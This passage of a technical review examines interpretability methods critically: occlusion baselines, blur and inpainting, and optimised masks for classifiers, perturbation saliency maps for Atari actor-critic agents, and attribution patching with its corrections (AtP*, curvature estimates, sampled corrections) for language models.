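| Deletion | It disappears and the text closes up | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, film reviews) |
| Zero vector | Its embedding becomes all zeros | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, film reviews) |
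| Sampled words | A language model fills the gap, and the classifier's outputs are averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The mask token may have done well because BERT and RoBERTa, unlike models that only predict the next token, had already learned to fill in masked words.

The poor result for sampled words is more surprising, since they produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for how unusual an input is to the model. But a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by changing what the text means, and with 80 per cent of a review missing, a language model has little text from which to infer the original opinion. The poor result may therefore come from new evidence in the replacement words rather than from unusual inputs.

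Hase and colleagues object that off-distribution inputs can make an occlusion map depend partly on the network's random initial weights, whereas readers expect it to reflect what the network learned from its data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words and never sees a mask token during training. The occlusion score of "excellent" is the output for "excellent" minus the output for the mask token, and the mask token's output depends largely on the random initial weights. Hase and colleagues reject the simplest objection to such inputs, that nobody can tell whether the score fell because of lost information or because of the strange input. They argue that for one trained network there is no ambiguity, since the replacement caused the change.

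### Blur, sampling and inpainting

Several fixes fill the occluded region with something closer to a real image. The simplest is to blur the region, which assumes that the readout depends on fine detail. Jain and colleagues found that blurred patches caused less missingness bias in ResNet-50 than patches of a fixed colour. But they could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred photograph, so blurring can leave much of the evidence in place and make the map understate the region's importance.

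Conditional sampling replaces a region with content that is probable given its surroundings. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2017. The score is

r(x) − average of r(x with region p replaced by a sample from P(p | rest of the image))

The method estimates the probabilities from the pixels around each patch. It relies on this estimate being good, and it needs several forward passes per patch instead of one. Ancona and colleagues report that it can take hours for a single image.

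Even with a perfect sampler, occlusion would miss some of the network's dependence on its input. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the training images and that the readout is x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1), occlusion with a zero baseline gives each pixel a score of 1. Conditional sampling gives each a score of 0, because each pixel determines the other and every sample restores the original value. The conditional score measures what a region adds to its surroundings, so a predictable region gets a low score even if the network relies on it.

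Inpainting uses a generative model to draw one plausible replacement. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it because conventional masks create unrealistic images. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) gives examples of this problem, in which deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels changed the predictions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer, although most of the photograph was still visible.

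Cohen and colleagues cover between 10 and 50 per cent of an image, starting with the patches that a saliency map ranks highest. They use the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill the gap with the network's second-ranked class, and count a success only if the network now predicts that class. This excludes accidental changes to unrelated classes such as "jigsaw puzzle". On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first under deletion, blurring and averaging, while inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or the related method FullGrad. The researchers suspect that SmoothGrad, which highlights scattered pixels, had benefited from the damage that conventional masks do to an image.

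The test removes evidence for the original class but also adds evidence for a rival one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removal. It also depends on what the generator can draw. Cohen and colleagues had to leave out classes that Stable Diffusion renders poorly, and stopped at 50 per cent because larger gaps often let the generator add a second object.

*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) describes two more risks. The generator fills the masked area according to its own priors, and it may also alter parts of the image outside the mask. The study removed objects from scenes to compare how people and vision-language models describe them. When all the images were regenerated with a different kind of generator, the difference between people and models remained statistically significant. Anyone who makes an occlusion map with inpainted patches could run the same check,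 and could also compare the pixels outside the patch before and after inpainting.

### Optimised masks

A researcher can also let the network's response determine the shape of the mask. Fong and Vedaldi proposed this in 2017. As Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, restate it, the search looks for the mask m that maximises

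r(image with everything outside m blurred) − λ · (area of m) − β · (roughness of m)

The readout can be a class score or a hidden activation. The search starts from an initial mask and repeatedly adjusts it using the gradient of this expression with respect to the mask's values. Optimised masks therefore combine occlusion with gradient methods, since gradients guide the search but the network runs on the altered image at every step.

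The penalty on roughness is necessary because an unrestricted search tends to find adversarial masks. Fong and Vedaldi found that these masks change the network's response through a carefully shaped disturbance, without removing the relevant object. The penalty makes such masks harder to form, but it also assumes that the evidence lies in compact regions, so the method may miss a thin line or scattered texture.

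The weights λ and β also have no natural values, and different choices give different masks. Fong and colleagues therefore fix the area in advance and allow only smooth masks. They search separately for masks covering 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the image, and report the smallest that keeps the readout at least as high as it is on the original image. Each search takes 1,600 steps, so one image needs 9,600 forward and backward passes.

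They interpret the result as showing that no smaller mask would be enough. That interpretation holds only if every search finds the best mask of its size, which a gradient-based search doesn't guarantee.

Redundancy affects these masks too. For the capped unit at (1, 1), the smallest mask that keeps the activation at 1 shows one input and hides the other, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Fong and colleagues also describe the opposite search, for the region whose removal lowers the readout most, which here has to include both inputs. It is therefore a sign of redundancy when the smallest region whose removal destroys the response is much larger than the smallest region that preserves it.

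Hase and colleagues found evidence that searching can exploit unusual inputs in text as well. On SNLI, their best search method selected at most half of the words to keep. Ordinary models were on average 1.65 points more confident in their original prediction with only those words than with the full text. For models that had also trained on masked text, the best selections lowered confidence by 14.16 points. The ordinary models' confidence with so few words therefore came largely from their lack of training on masked text.

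Jain and colleagues tested optimised masks on ResNet-50, using black patches instead of blur. They blacked out the patches that each method ranked highest, and the optimised masks changed the predictions no faster than a random ranking did. But blacking out random patches was already enough to flip ResNet-50's predictions, so the test couldn't have detected a good mask.

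## What do the two methods show about a game-playing agent's value estimate and memory?

A game-playing agent chooses an action and predicts future reward from each frame, so a researcher can ask whether the choice and the prediction depend on the same parts of the picture. The Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied are actor-critics. The actor, also called the policy, is the part of the network that scores the actions, and the critic is the part that predicts reward, which is called the value estimate. The network turns the actor's scores, called logits, into probabilities as a classifier does, and these probabilities determine the next action. The critic gives later rewards less weight. Greydanus and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The actor and the critic both compute their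 outputs from the same 256 memory units.

### Blurring one region of a frame

In symbols, the blur that Greydanus and colleagues apply to a region is

altered frame = (1 − M) × original frame + M × blurred frame

where M is their bell-shaped mask. If π is the vector of logits and V is the value estimate, the scores for the region are

actor's score = ½ ‖π(original) − π(altered)‖²

critic's score = ½ (V(original) − V(altered))²

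The blur changes only the current frame. The memory units still hold whatever they took from earlier frames.

Greydanus and colleagues interpret these scores as finite-difference estimates of the gradient in one direction, squared. If d is the altered frame minus the original and g is the gradient of V, then for a small change

critic's score ≈ ½ (g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …)²

They argue that the full gradient can point toward an image unlike any frame of the game, whereas d always points toward a slightly blurrier frame. They hypothesise that this difference makes their maps easier to interpret.

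The approximation could be checked with a test that their paper doesn't include. A researcher could compute g with one backward pass, combine it with d for each of the 256 regions, and compare the result with the measured scores. If the two maps matched, the benefit would come entirely from the choice of direction, and the 256 extra forward passes would be unnecessary.

Greydanus and colleagues argue against gradient maps on the basis of appearance. Researchers who study agents usually call these maps Jacobian saliency, after the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Greydanus and colleagues show a Jacobian map next to their own and describe the quality of Jacobian maps as generally poor. This comparison is evidence about which map people can read more easily, but not about which is more faithful to the network.

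Blurring can also miss something that a gradient detects. Suppose a ball occupies the middle pixel of a column of three, and the value estimate is 2x₁ − 2x₃, where x₁ is the top pixel and x₃ the bottom one, so the estimate is higher when the ball is higher. A full blur turns the frame (0, 1, 0) into (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The value estimate is 0 in both cases, because the blur spreads the ball equally upward and downward. The gradient is (2, 0, −2), which shows that moving the ball would change the estimate. A real value estimate is unlikely to be this symmetrical, but the effects of a blur could still partly cancel.

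### Differences between the actor and the critic

Gradient maps had already suggested that an agent's value estimates and its actions depend on different evidence. Wang and colleagues claimed in 2016 that, in a network playing the racing game Enduro, the part that estimated the value of a state was sensitive to the road. They said the part that estimated each action's advantage over the alternatives was sensitive to cars only when they were immediately in front (cited in Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*).

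Greydanus and colleagues report similar differences in their occlusion maps. In Space Invaders, the alien that the agent was about to shoot became salient first for the actor and then for the critic. They interpret this as aiming followed by anticipation of the reward. In Breakout, the critic's map was fairly inactive until the far left of the brick wall became salient, and that region stayed salient for the next 70 frames while the agent dug a tunnel through it. A single layer computes both outputs from the same memory units, so the two maps must differ because this layer weights the units differently for each output.

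Their strong Pong agent is harder to interpret. As the ball approached, the map showed little besides the agent's own paddle, and the ball was hardly salient. After the agent hit a winning shot, the ball was almost the only salient object. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits the deterministic movements of the ball and the opponent, and has overfitted to that opponent.

The same map could appear if the memory units already encode the ball's position and speed from earlier frames, because blurring the ball in one frame would then remove little information. Blurring it in several consecutive frames would help separate the two explanations, and changing the opponent's behaviour would test the overfitting claim directly.

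### The hint-pixel test

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their maps on agents for which they knew part of what the maps should show. They added a few pixels to the top of each frame, the brightest of which indicated the action that a strong expert agent rated most probable. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random values for the added pixels.

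Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the occlusion maps differed clearly in all three games. The hint pixels were salient for the agents that had learned to use them.

This experiment is the strongest evidence in the paper, but it tested an easy case, with a small, isolated cue in a fixed place. It also tested only the blur method, so a gradient map might have found the hints too. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, note that this is the only experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps, and that they had inserted the feature themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm their interpretations of Pong, Space Invaders or Breakout.

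A survey of 31 students tested whether saliency maps help non-experts. The students watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them, and chose the agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
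| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, the number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18, and 67.7 per cent identified the hint pixels as the hint-reading agent's main source of information. All the students saw the plain videos first, so part of the change could come from a second viewing. The survey also can't show how people would do with a misleading map.

### Shrinking the memory by one per cent

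The memory units form an LSTM layer, which stores a value for each unit, called its cell state, and updates it at every frame. Cell states have no position in the picture, so there is no region to blur. Greydanus and colleagues instead reduced the whole cell-state vector by 1 per cent and measured the change in the policy. Repeating this at every frame gives a curve of that change over time.

In Pong and Breakout, the policy was most sensitive to changes in the memory just before the ball reached the paddle. The pattern in Space Invaders was less clear. Greydanus and colleagues call the results preliminary and caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the network's encoding of the current frame by 1 per cent, as was done to the memory, could test this. If sensitivity to both changes peaked before contact, the peak would be weak evidence of anything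 specific to memory.

A change of 1 per cent is so small that this perturbation test is almost a gradient method. Each logit changes by about

−0.01 × (c₁ ∂logit/∂c₁ + c₂ ∂logit/∂c₂ + …)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the cell states. Apart from the factor of −0.01, this is gradient times input, added up over the memory units.

The test can therefore miss saturated memory. An LSTM passes each cell state through the function tanh, which flattens out near 1. If the cell state is 3, tanh gives 0.995. Shrinking the cell state by 1 per cent lowers this output by only 0.0003, while setting it to zero lowers the output by 0.995. A memory stored as a large cell state could appear unimportant, and repeating the test with larger reductions would reveal the problem.

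The curve describes how the memory affects the policy. To find out what put a value into memory, a researcher would use a cell state as the readout and either alter an earlier frame or differentiate with respect to it. Gradients require far less computation for this. Occluding 256 regions in each of the last ten frames takes 14,080 single-frame forward passes, because the network must also process every frame after the altered one. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all ten frames. Both methods hold the later frames fixed, although an agent with a different memory might have moved differently and seen different frames.

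### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Most conclusions about agents name a concept or a strategy, which goes beyond what a map is defined to measure. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 such claims. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the behaviour, but only three came with an additional experiment. Eight of the claims, including those about aiming and tunnelling, came from Greydanus and colleagues' paper, and none of these eight came with an additional experiment.

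Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on their own actor-critic agents, which had no memory cells. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers edit the game state. Moving an enemy in ToyBox produces a complete, valid frame, avoiding the off-distribution inputs that patches and blurs create. For each edited state, they drew gradient maps, Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps, and object maps, which are made by painting over a whole object with the background colour.

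The first explanation was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim the ball at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. However, shifting the wall sideways made the tunnel less salient toward the left and more salient toward the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the pattern either. The agent's response therefore depended on location, which counts against it having a general concept of a tunnel. The original map could still be accurate for the original frame.

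The second case was Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the score display in four ways: they periodically reset it to zero, periodically replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one value, or counted it down from 3,000. All four reduced the reward by varying amounts, but the score's saliency changed over time much as it had before.

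They conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was weak, between 0.04 and 0.27. They call all but one of these correlations insignificant, but three of the four are significant by the p-values in their appendix. However, the experiment supports the maps on one point, because the maps marked the score as important and changing the score harmed the agent's play. The maps didn't show which changes would do the most harm, but a map of sensitivity in one frame can't be expected to predict the reward over 1,000 steps.

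The third explanation was that the Amidar agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them. If so, enemies should become more salient as they approach. Atrey and colleagues measured the correlation between distance and saliency for five enemies, first in ordinary play and then after moving the enemies. A negative correlation means closer enemies were more salient.

| Map | Ordinary play | After moving enemies |
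|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blur | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 for every enemy |

Atrey and colleagues describe these results as showing no correlation for any of the methods, but the blur maps showed a modest, statistically significant correlation for all five enemies in ordinary play. That correlation mostly disappeared when they moved the enemies, which suggests that something else in the game had caused it. The exact zeros for the gradient maps are odd and could mean that the maps were blank at the enemies' positions.

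They recommend using saliency maps to explore and generate hypotheses, not as explanations. One example from Greydanus and colleagues fits this use. The maps of their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led them to check the reward, and they found that the agents received no penalty for being caught.

A gradient version of such interventions may become possible. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program that reproduces all 64 supported games exactly and also supplies approximate derivatives with respect to its memory. In principle, the chain rule could then give the derivative of an agent's value estimate with respect to the byte that stores an enemy's position. Their demonstration only traces how the joystick affects the screen and involves no agent.

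### Five occlusion methods compared

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. The methods were Greydanus and colleagues' blur, square patches, RISE, LIME and SARFA, which is designed to isolate the evidence for the chosen action. The agents were deep Q-networks, which have no separate critic. Each output is a Q-value, the predicted future reward if the agent takes a particular action now. A Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action.

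A weight-randomisation test showed a weakness in the blur method. When Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer's weights, the blur method's maps changed much less than the maps made with square patches. Using black instead of blur made little difference, but the maps became far more dependent on the trained weights when the researchers measured the change in the chosen action's output instead of the squared change in all the outputs.

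If occluding a region changes the last hidden layer by a vector δ, the outputs change by Wδ, where W is the output layer's weight matrix. For a random W, the squared length of Wδ is on average proportional to the squared length of δ. A map based on all the outputs therefore mainly shows how much occluding each region changes the hidden layer, and it can look much the same with random output weights. The critic's map should have less of this problem because it depends on a single output.

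Logits, like a classifier's raw scores, can also all shift by the same amount without changing any probability. A change from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1) leaves the probabilities the same but still gives the region an actor score of 1.5. Subtracting each vector's average logit before comparing the vectors would correct this.

Huber and colleagues also measured faithfulness with an insertion test, restoring 84 pixels at a time to a fully covered frame. The scores below are averages for the Q-value, and higher scores are better.

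| Map | Pac-Man, black cover | Pac-Man, random cover | Frostbite, black cover | Frostbite, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Grey patches | about random | 2.98 | about random | 3.54 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The patches did well under only one type of cover, and which type depended on the patches' colour. The blur method performed about as well as a random map throughout. Results also varied greatly between states, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for the first score in the table.

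No method was best for both parts of the Q-value. With a black cover, SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games, and black patches did well on the Q-value itself. All the other methods regularly marked the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did. The score is good evidence about the value of a state but needn't favour any action, so both kinds of map can be right.

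### Gradients and blur on the same hidden layer

Huber and colleagues did not include gradient methods, which are still used for agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes applications of Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applying gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, the blur method and layer-wise relevance propagation to the same kinds of agents.

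They took the internal state to be the last hidden layer, whose 512 units feed both the actor and the critic in the actor-critic agents. They measured the effect of the blur as half the squared change in the layer's vector. Their formula for the gradient gives 512 derivatives per pixel but doesn't specify how to combine them into one number. They then added up the saliency inside each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged the totals over 50 inputs.

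On these coarse totals, the methods largely agreed. In Breakout, all four indicated that two value-based agents, DQN and QR-DQN, relied heavily on the bricks. For the two actor-critic agents, A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did. With relevance propagation, the bricks' share was about 60 per cent for the value-based agents and 20 per cent for the actor-critics.

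A behavioural test supported this difference between the two kinds of agent. Changing the colour of the bricks left the value-based agents almost unable to play at some stages of training, while the actor-critics played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The prediction from the saliency maps held up in this test, perhaps because it concerned reliance on one object over many frames rather than a strategy.

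Beylier and colleagues also measured how much saliency fell outside the objects in a custom version of Pong. The background received more than 60 per cent of the total for the gradient, SmoothGrad and the blur. This doesn't support the claim that blur maps are much better focused than gradient maps, although the causes probably differ. Gradient maps tend to have scattered bright pixels, whereas a blur several pixels wide affects a small ball even when the blur is centred on the background beside it.

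The agreement between gradients and blur is limited evidence. The two methods can give the bricks the same average share while disagreeing about every frame. Beylier and colleagues also took absolute values, so the totals don't show whether an object raised or lowered a unit's activation. And because the actor and critic share the hidden layer, agreement there doesn't establish that the methods would agree about the value estimate alone.

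## How well does a gradient predict the effect of changing a hidden activation?

Most of the maps so far show which parts of the input produced an internal state. To find out what a state causes, a researcher has to change the activation itself, as Greydanus and colleagues did when they shrank an agent's memory by 1 per cent. Researchers who study language models usually replace an activation completely, and a gradient can poorly predict the effect of such a large change.

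### Activation patching with two prompts

Activation patching replaces a hidden activation with the value it has on another input. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a pair of prompts about cities. A language model should continue "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country:" with "China". To test one neuron at the position of the city's name, a researcher would:

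1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt and record the readout, such as the logarithm of the probability of "Spain".
2. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store the neuron's activation.
3. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt again, but insert the stored activation and let the later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the original readout from the new one.

If "Spain" becomes much less probable, the model was using information in that neuron that differs between the two cities. A neuron that responds only to the layout of the prompt has the same activation for both cities, so patching it changes nothing.

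Replacing an activation in a run on the Barcelona prompt with the one from the Beijing prompt is a form of occlusion, with the Beijing activation as the baseline. The neuron takes that value on a real input, although the activations around it still come from the Barcelona prompt. This replacement tests whether the model needs the original activation to answer "Spain". The reverse test inserts an activation from the Barcelona prompt into a run on the Beijing prompt, and shows whether that activation is enough to make the model answer "Spain".

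Measuring the effect of changing one activation takes a forward pass. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### The gradient as a shortcut

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single backward pass. If an activation is h on the first prompt and h′ on the second, the estimate is

r(h′) − r(h) ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂r/∂h

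with the derivative taken on the first prompt. When h is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the products for its entries are added up. The formula is gradient times input with h′ as the baseline instead of zero, and with the sign reversed because it gives the change that the replacement causes. Two forward passes supply the activations, and the backward pass supplies the derivatives for every component.

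Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the method fails if the readout measures how far the model's output has moved from its original value, because every derivative is then zero. They instead used readouts such as the difference between the raw scores of the right and wrong answers. The squared distance used for the Atari agents also has zero derivatives for this reason.

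If the readout is a linear function of the activation, the estimate is exact. Otherwise, with δ = h′ − h, its error is

r(h′) − r(h) − δ · ∂r/∂h = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the readout with respect to h. The first term describes curvature, meaning how the slope changes as the activation moves toward h′. For a single activation, it is half the second derivative times δ². The remainder appears because the curvature also changes along the way, and for a smooth readout its upper bound grows with the cube of the activation difference.

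Take the readout r = 1 − e^(−h) at h = 0, where the slope is 1 and the second derivative is −1:

| Activation difference | Exact effect | Attribution patching | With curvature term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 3 | −1.5 |

The curvature term almost removes the error for the smallest difference and reduces it for the middle one. It makes the estimate for the largest difference worse and gives it the wrong sign.

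### Poor estimates, good rankings

Syed, Rager and Conmy applied attribution patching to edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. They wanted to recover circuits, small sets of components and connections that perform a particular task. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits for three tasks: naming the recipient in sentences like "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", completing the documentation of a Python function, and choosing a later date than the one in the prompt.

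The main comparison was with ACDC, an automated search that tests edges with activation patching and removes those with little effect. Attribution patching scored every edge once and kept the highest-scoring ones. On two of the three tasks, it separated the edges of the known circuit from the others better than ACDC did, with far less computation. On the third, one version of ACDC did better.

On the Python task, Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching and found an R² of 0.27, so a straight line fitted to the estimates accounts for only 27 per cent of the variation in the exact effects. The line had a slope of 0.531, which they take to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a weak correlation by itself flattens a fitted line. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so an ordinary least-squares line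 would have a slope of about 0.52 even if both sets of scores had the same spread.

The outliers are more direct evidence of overestimates. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation on one outlying edge from its original value to its replacement. The readout rose steeply at first and then flattened, like the exponential curve above, so the initial slope overestimated the effect. The other outlying edges they examined behaved the same way.

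A method with such poor estimates can still recover a circuit, because it only has to score the edges that matter above the others. Suppose six edges have exact effects of 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimates are 2, 1, 4, 0, 0 and 0. R² is only 0.24, but any cutoff between 0 and 1 separates the three edges that matter from the others. The real scores showed a similar separation. In the task about recipients, only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates above 0.25 or below −0.25.

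ACDC removes edges as it goes, so each measurement depends on what it has already removed. The comparison with ACDC therefore doesn't test attribution patching against exact patching of every edge in the intact model. Syed and colleagues scored both methods against circuits that people had found, which they acknowledge are imperfect. On the Python task, running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept worked better than attribution patching alone, so exact measurements still helped.

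Kramár and colleagues compared estimates of each component's effect with the results of exact patching. They measured how many forward passes a researcher needs to find the components with the largest effects by ranking them on an estimate and then checking them one at a time. On Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every other approximation they tried, including one that patches random groups of components. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text than on matched prompts. The study tested the ranking but did not report how closely the estimates matched the size of the effects.

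### Important components with small estimates

Under this procedure, an overestimate leads to one unnecessary check. An underestimate is more serious because the researcher may never get far enough down the ranking to test the component. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the scores from these comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1. When one score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1 and barely responds to small changes in the scores.

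Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's, which gives the first a weight of 0.998. Patching the query makes the first score 2 lower than the second, and the first position's weight falls to 0.119. Before patching, the slope of the weight with respect to the score difference is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, while the actual fall is 0.88.

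To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use the gradient only from the attention weights onward. The estimate in the example would then start from the true fall of 0.88. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. For attention components on the city prompts, this change accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking.

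Cancellation is the other cause. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total.

GradDrop addresses cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. Suppose the network has ten layers and the indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight leaves the estimate at 0.1. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers, which gives 10.8/9 = 1.2. The result is this close to the true effect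 only by coincidence, but the component is no longer easy to overlook.

Kramár and colleagues looked for signs of cancellation in three neurons that had been among the worst misses before GradDrop. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, two indirect effects must have cancelled each other. GradDrop helps less when a researcher averages over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

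The two repairs together make up the method AtP\*. It can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the components it ranked low. They use the results to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

### Correcting for curvature

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate the curvature term rather than repairing particular failures. They argue that the relevant curvature comes from the whole network between the component and the output, and cannot be predicted well from the component's own activation function. In three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

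Zhang and Wang present this as a reason why earlier repairs, including AtP\*, are incomplete, but their main comparison leaves out AtP\* because it works on different units. AtP\*'s softmax repair applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into a strong nonlinearity, so local information may be more useful there than for the neurons Zhang and Wang tested.

A researcher can calculate the curvature term without computing the whole matrix H. They compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result with respect to h. This gives the vector Hδ, whose dot product with δ is δᵀHδ. This takes one forward and two backward passes, but it has to be repeated for each component.

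When δ is large, the correction can overshoot, as it did in the last row of the exponential example. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the path from h to h′ into equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each. With K steps, the upper bound on the error shrinks by a factor of K². In the exponential example with a difference of 3, five steps give 0.885, close to the exact value of 0.950.

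They tested the corrections on five model families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were to name a recipient, complete a fact, and choose a number greater than the one in the prompt. To create the second prompt, they swapped a name in the first task and replaced one token with a random one in the others. The errors below are averaged over the five components with the largest exact effects and given as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Integrated gradients here follows the path from h to h′.

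| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

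Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on the larger models because they estimated that each task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor. They say the one-step correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent. In their main comparison, however, the reduction is that large in only one of 14 combinations of model and task, and on Pythia-410M the correction doubles the error.

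The results for facts are harder to explain. With enough points, integrated gradients along this path should reproduce the exact effect, by the same theorem that makes an occlusion score an average derivative, and correction in several steps should converge on it too. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agree closely with each other but still leave an error of about 41 per cent. Either the slope changes very abruptly along the path, or part of the error doesn't come from curvature. For example, the exact test and the gradient calculation might measure slightly different changes, or the arithmetic might be too imprecise.

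When the correction works, it can change which components a researcher finds. In the recipient task, a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest exact effect. Attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th; the correction moved it up to 12th. Even without the correction, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads in this task.

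Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag estimates that may be unreliable. Their reliability score is the absolute value of this term divided by the absolute value of the original estimate. In the exponential example, the score is 0.5 for a difference of 1 and 1.5 for a difference of 3. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the components. These included 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

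On GPT-2, they report that correcting only flagged components gave 97 per cent of the improvement for 28 per cent of the computation. That saving seems inconsistent with the formula, because the score requires the same second derivatives as the one-step correction. Once a researcher has calculated a component's score, correcting that component takes no further computation. The score seems more useful for deciding which components need several steps or an exact measurement.

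### Learning from a few exact measurements

A few exact measurements can also show how the other estimates go wrong. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts with a small demonstration on GPT-2, in which four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. The components' errors on one set of prompts also correlated strongly with their errors on another.

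For a single prompt, their method measures the exact effect of changing each of 256 neurons in a layer. It chooses 64 of them evenly across the range of estimated effects, finds the median error in this sample, and adds that amount to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest remaining estimates. The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If the sampled errors were −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0 and 3, the median would shift the estimates by −0.1, whereas the mean would shift them by 0.52.

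On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when the researchers used the same computing time to check more of the largest estimates. The reduction was 11 to 24 per cent on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 per cent on Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons per layer. The sample has to be representative, because calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

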